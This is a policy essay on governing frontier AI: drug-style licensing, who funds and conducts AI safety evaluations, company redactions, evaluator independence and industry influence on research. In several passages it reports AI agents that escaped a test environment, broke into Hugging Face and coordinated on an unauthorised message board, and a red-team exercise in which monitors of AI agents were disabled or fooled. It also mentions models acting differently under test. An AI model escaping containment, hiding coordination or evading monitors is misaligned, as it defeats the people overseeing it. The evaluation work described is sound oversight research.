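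The definition also made false alarms hard to find. A case qualified only if scientists had at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist, so doubtful cases were not counted as false alarms, which worked against the critics. The suspected link between mobile phones and brain cancer was listed as undecided in 2013, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

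A more serious problem is that Hansen and Tickner asked whether a risk was real, not whether the rule was worth its cost. The ban on asbestos pipe would easily pass their test, since asbestos causes cancer, but it might still have been a poor way to spend up to $227 million. They also excluded rules that created new dangers, one of Sunstein's main concerns.

Some of the harm done by precaution is never recorded. In a comment on the volume, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics pointed out that each decision prevents other benefits and harms that might have affected different people. Nobody can check the safety record of a drug that a company abandoned because the trials would have cost too much. Missed dangers are easier to study because they leave victims, so the large number of them in the two volumes doesn't prove that they are more common than the harms of precaution.

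### Licensing AI like a drug

Several writers have proposed that governments require approval for the most advanced AI models before release, as the FDA does for drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for serious consideration of such a system, introduced in stages, with some preparations made well before any model needs approval. It notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. But a program that looks for tumours in X-rays has one task and a known group of patients, so testers can count how often it is right, whereas a general-purpose model has no single task or known group of users.

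The older regimes suggest three defaults for AI:

| Regime | What a developer would do before release | What would keep a dangerous model off the market |
|---|---|---|
| TSCA, as passed in 1976 | Notify the government, usually without test results | Officials prove an unreasonable risk |
| REACH | File test results | Officials find the danger and prove that it justifies a restriction |
| Drug approval | Persuade an official that the model is safe enough | The developer fails to persuade the official |

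SB 1047 was closest to REACH, because developers would have had to test their models and keep records but would not have needed permission to release them. Europe's experience with REACH suggests that such a law can produce a lot of information quickly, but that much of it may be poor unless officials have the staff and expertise to check it.

A drug-style licence would go further, because a developer could no longer benefit from a lack of evidence the way Ethyl did. But the licence would not by itself change who designs the tests. If developers tested their own models and chose which results to submit, officials could see mostly favourable results, like a doctor reading about antidepressants in 2008. Officials would need every result, including the failures, and outside researchers would need to see enough of the results to notice what officials had missed.

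AI also lacks several things that make drug trials work. A drug comes in a fixed dose, but a model's abilities depend on how long it can work on an answer, which tools it has and how many copies work together. Developers often update their models, whereas an approved pill stays chemically the same.

Drug trials need an outcome that researchers can count. Merck's trial detected a difference in heart attacks because several patients in every thousand had one. An AI catastrophe might be so rare that no affordable trial would include one, and it could hurt people who had never used the model. Testers therefore rely on substitutes, such as whether a model can answer questions about pathogens. Like cholesterol levels in a statin trial, these substitutes may not reliably predict the actual harm.

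Choosing the people for an AI trial is also hard. Patients in a drug trial resemble those who will later take the drug, and they want it to work. The people who matter most for AI misuse may be a few skilled attackers who will try thousands of approaches, and nobody can recruit a random sample of them. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, which pills do not do.

Carpenter, the political scientist who studies capture, has also written a history of the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying the drug approval system would work poorly for frontier AI. One problem is that it is unclear what the regulated product would be, since one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third connect it to a bank's computers. They think better testing methods and experience with other AI rules could make approval more workable.

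The timing of a licence would matter too. A licence required only for release would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face after getting out of a test environment. Congress faced a similar problem in 1962. American women had taken unapproved thalidomide, so Congress made companies submit their plans before testing drugs on people. An AI law modelled on this rule would set conditions for how developers contain a powerful model during testing.

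## Who tests frontier AI models and who pays for the tests

AI developers run most of the safety tests they report, much as drug makers design and pay for most trials of their own drugs. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined 75 public system cards for frontier models and traced every evaluation they cited to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68 percent were internal, meaning that the developer tested its own model. That leaves an average of about two external evaluations per card.

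The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some developers fund evaluators that help test their models. A small group of foundations, companies and governments provides much of the money, and the funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. This doesn't necessarily imply wrongdoing, because few donors care about testing AI for catastrophic risks, and those who do will naturally support several evaluators. But if one large donor lost interest or disliked a result, several evaluators could lose funding at once.

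The 68 percent figure is based on what developers report in their system cards, not on all the testing that takes place. A developer that published more of its own tests would raise the internal share, even though its readers would be better informed. A multiple-choice test that takes an afternoon also counts as much as an investigation that takes weeks. The count excludes work that outsiders publish independently, which matters a lot for some subjects. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Goswami and colleagues reviewed 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources. They found that developers report little about subjects such as bias, privacy and labour, and that what they report is often superficial.

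The funding map has a different weakness. It includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it might omit free use of a model or a confidential contract. If evaluators who take developers' money are less willing to disclose it, the study understates how common such ties are.

### Who pays the outside evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small field of private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government ones, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Many focus on one kind of risk. SecureBio, for example, works on biology, and Apollo Research is best known for testing models for scheming.

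Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so a developer can't punish them by withholding a fee. The job of the UK's AI Security Institute is to inform governments, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its evaluation team, built up since November 2023, as one of the largest in the world. But public funding doesn't guarantee access to models, because developers still choose whether to take part. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

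METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and it relies mainly on donations. Its website lists supporters such as the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The list also includes the UK's AI Security Institute, so METR gets some of its funding from another evaluator. METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

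METR's wording of that rule doesn't mention people who have invested in an AI company or used to work for one. METR also gets a significant amount of free model use from the companies, and relies on it for evaluations, research and engineering. This free use is worth money, and a company that disliked METR's work could presumably stop providing it.

Thorough outside testing costs millions of dollars a year. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, including a regular assessment of whether the industry poses a near-term risk of losing control of its systems. At its late-2025 revenue of about $7 billion a year, Anthropic would have taken in $5 million in under seven hours. The companies can easily afford outside testing, but an evaluator that wants to be independent of them has to find the money somewhere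 else.

### What companies could keep out of METR's reports

A company can influence what an evaluator publishes without paying it, by attaching conditions to access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes such conditions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR study their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning those models write before they answer, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked the companies which non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote a public report on all four. No company had the right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

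However, any company could have left the project before approving its information, and METR had agreed not to disclose the departure. Four companies finished, but a fifth could have dropped out after a bad result without readers knowing. The unpublished antidepressant trials created the same problem.

METR stands by its conclusions, but it wrote in a note that it needs good working relationships with the companies and that this had affected the project's design and some smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

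The terms of METR's work with Anthropic have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions when Anthropic checked the review. A newer agreement took effect in October 2026.

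| METR's work | Could a company stop publication? | What could it remove? |
|---|---|---|
| Public report on four companies, February to March 2026 | No, but it could leave the project silently beforehand | Non-public information about itself |
| Review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Yes | Anything |
| Work inside Anthropic from October 2026 | No | Sensitive information in predefined categories, as Anthropic interprets them |

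### Six evaluators in Anthropic's offices

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models with limited access to the companies that built them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether a company's own safeguards are good enough. An embedded evaluator has access close to that of the company's employees.

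METR had already used such access to learn two things that nobody could have learned by questioning a public chatbot. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model, to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models, whose reasoning the company can read, to do the same.

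In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and Anthropic signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

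EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information in predefined categories, but Anthropic decides what falls into them.

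A month before those terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too close to the company, had too few staff, and had no authority there that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The promise not to veto findings answers part of this criticism, but Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal powers, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

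Removing METR after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some leverage. But Anthropic set a stricter standard in its announcement, saying that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR gets no money from Anthropic, but its embedded team depends on Anthropic for workspace, equipment and evidence.

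Better access alone doesn't make a test good. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, pointed out that evaluators need the right expertise and results are hard to compare when everyone uses different methods. Testing a model alone may also miss what it can do with better software around it. Hugging Face may itself become an evaluator, but these are real weaknesses of the field.

### An estimate without most of its evidence

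The redaction problem soon arose under the new access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's AI development. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the post, which is broader than the categories in the October announcement.

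Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If it has found ways to speed up AI research, publishing them would help its rivals and might make a race between them more dangerous. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. So readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing, unlike a doctor reading about antidepressants in 2008.

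Even so, outsiders can't check METR's reasoning against the redacted evidence. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to put it together. When a company redacts more, the public has to rely more on the evaluator's word, so the evaluator's independence matters more.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had warned about relying on private judgment a few weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk mainly of auditing AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Unlike accountants, who can check a company's books against accepted rules, AI evaluators have to work out the rules as they test, and other researchers can't help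 with that unless they can see the evidence.

The assessment gave the public information that Anthropic had not. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of a report Anthropic wrote in August with the version METR read. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the version METR read, Anthropic was more hesitant. Its best guess was slightly under 2, and it suspected this was too high, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

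Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, and the gap is tiny compared with what the tobacco companies concealed. METR reported the gap within about three months, while people learned about the tobacco companies' private views decades later, from leaks and lawsuits.

### Shared donors and staff

Joe Bak-Coleman, who co-wrote the comparison of technology research with tobacco research, thinks that evaluators like METR only look independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, had published an open letter saying that companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In response, Bak-Coleman traced the members' donors and staff and found the same names recurring (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, 2026).

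One METR board member, for example, had also been a founding adviser at Transluce. The head of another organisation, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI, for a university centre that received money from effective altruist donors, and for Longview Philanthropy. Longview is a grant-making group whose pooled funds support METR. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money, and many fund work on AI risk. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

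He asks readers to imagine a charity built on oil money paying for the group that inspects BP and Shell. He also quotes METR's own policy that staff should consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict of interest would trust the assessment materially less. He expects to hear that the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles or that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the whole structure is the problem, whatever the people in it intend, and that the public has to be able to trust it.

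In a statement Gyges quotes, METR conceded that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. To address such concerns, METR refuses money from the companies, reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

Readers can use a disclosure to adjust their trust, but they can't tell from it how much to adjust. Similarly, Bak-Coleman's oil comparison gives good reason to worry about inspectors paid with oil money, but it doesn't show which way they would be biased. A charity with oil money might pay inspectors to go easy on Shell, or its donors might feel guilty about oil and pay them to be especially hard on the company. We would have to look at their inspections to find out which had happened.

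His standard would also be hard to meet soon. People who can test a frontier model have often learned how at an AI company or at an organisation that studies AI risk. An evaluator that excluded people from both would have few conflicts of interest but perhaps little expertise. That is a reason to bring in other kinds of donors and researchers over time, as the ICML study recommends, but it doesn't make the existing evaluators independent.

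### The complaint that evaluators are alarmist

Other critics look at the same donors and conclude that evaluators exaggerate the danger. In a post on X, Bass (2026) accused Anthropic of building a "regulatory capture machine" that begins with METR. Dustin Moskovitz, the early Anthropic investor who funds Coefficient Giving, put his Anthropic stock into a foundation, Good Ventures. Bass claims that this stock is worth more than $7 billion and supports the organisations that fund METR and the journalists who write about AI doom. On this account, frightening results hype Anthropic's models and create demand for evaluators.

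METR says it has accepted no money from AI companies, so Bass goes too far in writing that it is on Anthropic's payroll. METR's list of supporters doesn't name Good Ventures either, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, so it doesn't rule out an indirect connection.

The incentive is also less clear than Bass suggests, because the same money could give an evaluator a reason to sound either alarming or reassuring. If METR's income really depended on the value of Anthropic's stock, METR would stand to lose income by reporting a finding serious enough to make a government stop Anthropic's work.

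METR's published findings don't look simply alarmist. In its report on the four companies, METR concluded that in early 2026 their internal AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make one very robust. METR told its donors that it had put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment, the kind of evidence that Summerfield and colleagues criticised. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

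In the same report, published in May, METR predicted that robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. This is only one event, and METR's forecast was too vague to score precisely, but someone who had dismissed it as hype would have been less prepared for what OpenAI revealed in July.

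### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on what a company's employees are allowed to tell it. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published its findings in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety staff. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in. Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

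OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no specifics and didn't connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

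The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site and said the firings were making colleagues afraid to speak.

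Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and no document supports Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him. Wang's stated reason, if it is the real one, is unrelated to evaluators.

But the uncertainty can affect an evaluator's evidence. Even if OpenAI had a good case against Korbak, an employee might know only that METR's contact lost his job and says it was over how he talked to METR. That employee might then leave out an awkward detail the next time an evaluator asks. The company wouldn't have to redact anything, and the evaluator might not know that anything was missing, just as NASA's senior managers didn't know about the Thiokol engineers' objections.

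The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or limit its work with METR. OpenAI did not end that work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of embedded assessments. He welcomed this because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September. The researchers' fear of much narrower access may therefore still prove partly right.

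### Whether companies act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for public signs that evaluations change what developers do. Its four authors include Stephen Casper, the lead author of the critique of evidence-based AI policy. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk.

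For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a step such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and the company publicly attributed it to the finding.

A company could fail this demanding test while behaving well, for example by fixing a problem quietly or not crediting the outsider who found it. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154, then 57 percent of the significant findings would have had a proper response, compared with the 14 percent on record. The review is therefore much stronger evidence that companies don't document their responses than that they ignore evaluators. Undocumented responses are nearly as bad for a government as ignored findings, because it can't rely on fixes it can't verify.

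Officials didn't do much with the findings either. The review documents some policy use for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

Evaluations can change decisions, at least when a developer does the testing. In 2025, for example, several companies added safeguards over concerns about biological weapons. Outside reviewers have changed some documents. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, the second of which anticipated revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A more accurate report is useful, but a smaller change than a delayed release or a new safeguard.

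Some people who want much stricter rules think outside evaluations do more for the companies than for the public. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by someone at the campaign group ControlAI, argues that these evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. If a developer may release a model unless an evaluator finds something alarming, the evaluator has to prove danger, and a test that finds nothing starts to look like proof that the model is safe. The company gets credit for inviting scrutiny and still decides whether to release the model. Yew and Judge similarly argue that safety work can make law seem less urgent.

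The argument is right that a clean result would be weak evidence of safety, especially since evaluators often have little time and partial access. Its claim about the burden of proof is weaker. In most places the law never required developers to prove that a model was safe, so evaluators could hardly have relieved them of that duty. Without METR, developers would probably have released the same models in 2026, with less outside information about them. To show that evaluations had done harm, someone would need to find a legislature that was ready to pass a stricter rule and dropped it because outside testing seemed to be enough.

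### From ties to bias

Nobody seriously disputes that evaluators have ties to AI companies and their investors. The evidence is strong, though the details are incomplete. The ICML study found that developers fund some of their own evaluators, Bak-Coleman documented shared donors and careers, and METR has acknowledged using models for free and having social ties.

It is much less certain whether those ties change results. The best evidence is METR's admission that its relationships with companies affected which redactions it contested and that it sometimes withheld an unflattering claim. This affected a published report, though METR says it didn't alter the conclusions. The admission covers only one evaluator and one project. Neither the ICML study's map of funders nor Bak-Coleman's shows whether evaluators with different funders reach different results, as Barnes and Bero were able to test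 for passive smoking.

Such a test would be hard to run now. If most AI evaluators share the same few donors, there is hardly a comparison group. A better design would give two teams with different kinds of funding the same model for the same length of time, and have both write down their methods and thresholds for concern in advance. A government institute could be one of the teams.

Evidence is scarcest on the direction of any bias. METR's admission suggests that dependence on access makes evaluators more lenient. Donors who worry about AI, and staff who chose the work because they share that worry, might bias evaluations in the other direction. METR's mission statement says that humanity could lose control of advanced AI, and someone who believes that may read an ambiguous result as a warning.

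These pressures needn't cancel out, because they can affect different parts of the same report. An evaluator might be too alarming about AI in general while being too polite about individual companies. In its report on the four developers, METR warned frankly about the industry but tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A legislator could learn from the report that internal AI agents were becoming dangerous, but would get little help deciding which company to inspect first.

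## Industry ties in research and the evidence that reaches officials

Officials also learn about technology from academic research. Technology companies pay for some of that research, control much of the data it needs and employ some of its authors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare technology research with tobacco research and describe several ways a company can skew what scientists know without anyone faking a result. Most of their examples come from social media, which researchers have studied for longer than chatbots.

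### Influence without fraud

The simplest way for a company to keep evidence from officials is to leave it unpublished. Meta found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body image problems saw in their feeds, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. In a project under way in 2025, Meta agreed to give four outside laboratories data on its teenage users, but the laboratories may not ask which posts those teenagers saw, so they can't check Meta's finding.

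A company can also publish only its successes. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. But Facebook acted during a surge in hate speech around the protests of 2020, and hate speech rose and fell on other platforms too, so it might have fallen on Facebook without the bans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by Facebook about a failed attempt, so readers can't tell how many other things the company tried first.

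The design of a study can favour one answer even if the researchers report everything. When Twitter tested whether fact-checking notes reduced the spread of false posts, its researchers counted sharing only after a note had appeared. Most of the sharing had happened by then, so even a large drop in later sharing could be a small drop overall.

In another example, Meta used a more lenient significance test for benefits than for harms. The election study's apparent effect on votes for Donald Trump had an adjusted value of 0.076, which failed that study's test but would have passed the 0.1 cut-off Meta used in its study of well-being. The stricter method was better, so the lenient cut-off in the study of benefits needs justifying.

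Finally, a company can restrict access to its data. Academics in a data-sharing programme with Facebook waited almost two years for the data. After they had written several papers, they learned that it left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nothing suggests that Facebook did this on purpose, but outsiders had no other data to check it against. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

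### A funder that changes nobody's mind

Industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose honest work already suits it, is harder to notice. Suppose a product is harmful and 100 researchers each publish one study of it a year. Fifty run short experiments, which detect the harm 20 percent of the time. The other fifty track people over long periods and detect it 80 percent of the time. Each year, 10 + 40 = 50 of the 100 studies find harm.

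Now the manufacturer gives unconditional grants to everyone who runs short experiments, and each of them publishes five studies a year instead of one. Of the 300 studies now published, 90 find harm (50 short experiments and 40 others), so the share has fallen from 50 to 30 percent. Students tend to join well-funded laboratories. If 80 of the next 100 researchers run short experiments, only 96 of 420 studies will find harm, or 23 percent. Nobody has changed a method or hidden a result, and a reviewer who checked any one study would find nothing wrong.

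In heart medicine, drug companies similarly funded scientists whose methods tended to indicate that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent in the field.

The same grants could also make the literature more accurate. If the product were harmless and the long studies kept raising false alarms, the manufacturer would be paying for the better method. An official who discovers such funding should therefore not judge by the number of studies on each side, but still needs someone to compare the methods.

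### How common the ties are

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) was an early attempt to count ties between academics and large technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52 percent) had received grants or awards directly from such a company. Of the 33 in that group who had published on AI ethics, 19 (58 percent) had. When they also counted support during doctoral studies and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33 had a tie.

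The 97 percent figure is easy to misuse. It leaves out 16 authors on AI ethics whose histories were unclear, and it counts a summer internship the same as a large grant. The 52 percent figure is also uncertain. The funding of another 118 professors was unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 29 to 73 percent. Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that the companies meant to sway anyone.

More recently, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and checked what their authors had disclosed to readers. The researchers searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their staff within the three to five years for which the journals require disclosure.

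They found such ties for 49 percent of the articles, but a reader could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20 percent. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had one of these ties. About a third of the academic editors, who decide what to publish, also had ties, and the published articles disclosed none of those ties.

An article was counted if even one of its authors had an industry tie, and the most common tie was collaboration, so these numbers don't mean that companies paid for half the research. Only 21 percent of the 1,210 authors had any tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of industry support and collaboration. But public records miss a lot. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the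 public data.

Articles with industry ties got about twice as much attention as the others, including in policy documents, though better data or more famous authors might explain the difference. Ties were especially common in research on how users share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms themselves work. This pattern could reflect companies' preference for research that blames users, but it could also reflect scientists studying whatever data they could get. The study did not test whether ties changed the findings. Its authors also list industry ties, including Microsoft's support for a research centre to which two of them belong.

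### What is known about AI research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10 percent of the papers acknowledged industry funding, while about half acknowledged public or nonprofit funding. Twelve percent of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none.

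The 10 percent is a minimum because it counts only the funding that authors chose to acknowledge. The data also end in 2022 and leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Counting authors instead of grants gives a higher figure. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found an industry-affiliated author on about 28 percent of papers about language technology, and on more than a third in 2024. Readers can at least see these ties, since authors normally list their employer under the title.

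Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five companies and six American universities. The companies' papers increasingly concentrated on testing models and training them to behave well before release. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems after release, such as persuasion, misinformation and errors in medicine or finance.

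The universities' share was only 6 percent, which suggests that companies avoiding awkward subjects is not the full explanation. Academics have less reason to avoid these subjects, but they can't see the records of how people use the models. Because the companies control those records, they may be limiting what academics publish as well as what their own researchers publish.

These studies do not show how often AI researchers fail to disclose industry ties, since the 49 percent and 20 percent figures cover social media research and may not apply to AI. They also do not compare the conclusions of industry-funded and independent AI safety research, as other studies have done for passive smoking and drug trials.

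### What experts and news reports say about access

Officials rarely read conference papers, so a skewed literature matters only if it reaches them by other means. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how industry was influencing American policy. Interviewees named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence through academia in 10 and control of information in nine. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence at a conference who had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share of them had.

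Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and companies using rules against competitors came up in only three interviews. This is weak evidence against Sacks's view of capture. The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047, and Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also showed interviewees a list of mechanisms, which may have prompted some of the answers.

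Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to document such influence from news reports. They sorted companies' and governments' tactics into 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings and hiring former officials. They then coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common justification for the tactics in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

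The list helps identify tactics to look for, but the counts are weak evidence of how common each one is. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles with each other, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of AI summits and negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the shared articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Reporters can also cover a chief executive's speech more easily than a private meeting, which they may never hear about.

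The coding involved a lot of judgment. Two people coded each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Some of the categories assume bad faith. A company's public complaint about unfair rules counts as "playing victim", and the coders did not have to establish whether the rules were fair. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation, so their 249 instances are not a count of cases of capture.

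### What 2,664 public comments cited

Public comments leave a better record. An American agency that wants to issue a rule generally has to publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and consider them. Some legal scholars worry that this process invites information capture, in which a company gains control over a regulator's decisions by controlling the information the regulator relies on, or by flooding the regulator with more than it can handle. Only one of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned flooding, giving the example of industry comments on a federal guide to managing AI risks.

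Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in 40 federal dockets on AI. A docket is the file an agency opens for a proposed rule or a request for information. They started with 13,698 comments and removed those shorter than two pages, along with near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. After checking a language model against comments they had marked by hand, they used it to extract 26,540 citations. Just over half were to websites and a fifth were to research articles.

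Long comments contain more citations, so the researchers used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length. The model also allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented repeatedly. These are its estimates for a comment of typical length:

| Commenter | Citations | Research articles, compared with a business |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times as many |
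| Business | 4.0 | – |
| Trade body or coalition | 6.7 | No clear difference |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 times as many |
| Civil society group | 9.3 | 3.4 times as many |
| University | 9.6 | About 8 times as many |

Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade bodies each cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Trade bodies often represent the same businesses, yet they cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual firms and more than twice as many government sources. Firms may be leaving the legal argument to their trade bodies and using their own comments to describe what they do.

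The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies had done in public health consultations, but they found no reliable difference between businesses and other groups. Thirty-eight commenters, or 5 percent of those examined, made 55 percent of all the self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade bodies. But in an exploratory analysis of only 117 business self-citations, 64 percent were to work that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

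Tran and colleagues concluded that there was little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

### Why few citations can mean two things

The businesses' comments contained few sources, which is good evidence against the crudest version of flooding, in which businesses try to bury agencies in technical literature. But the result is compatible with another kind of information capture, in which companies withhold information, because their comments would then also contain few sources.

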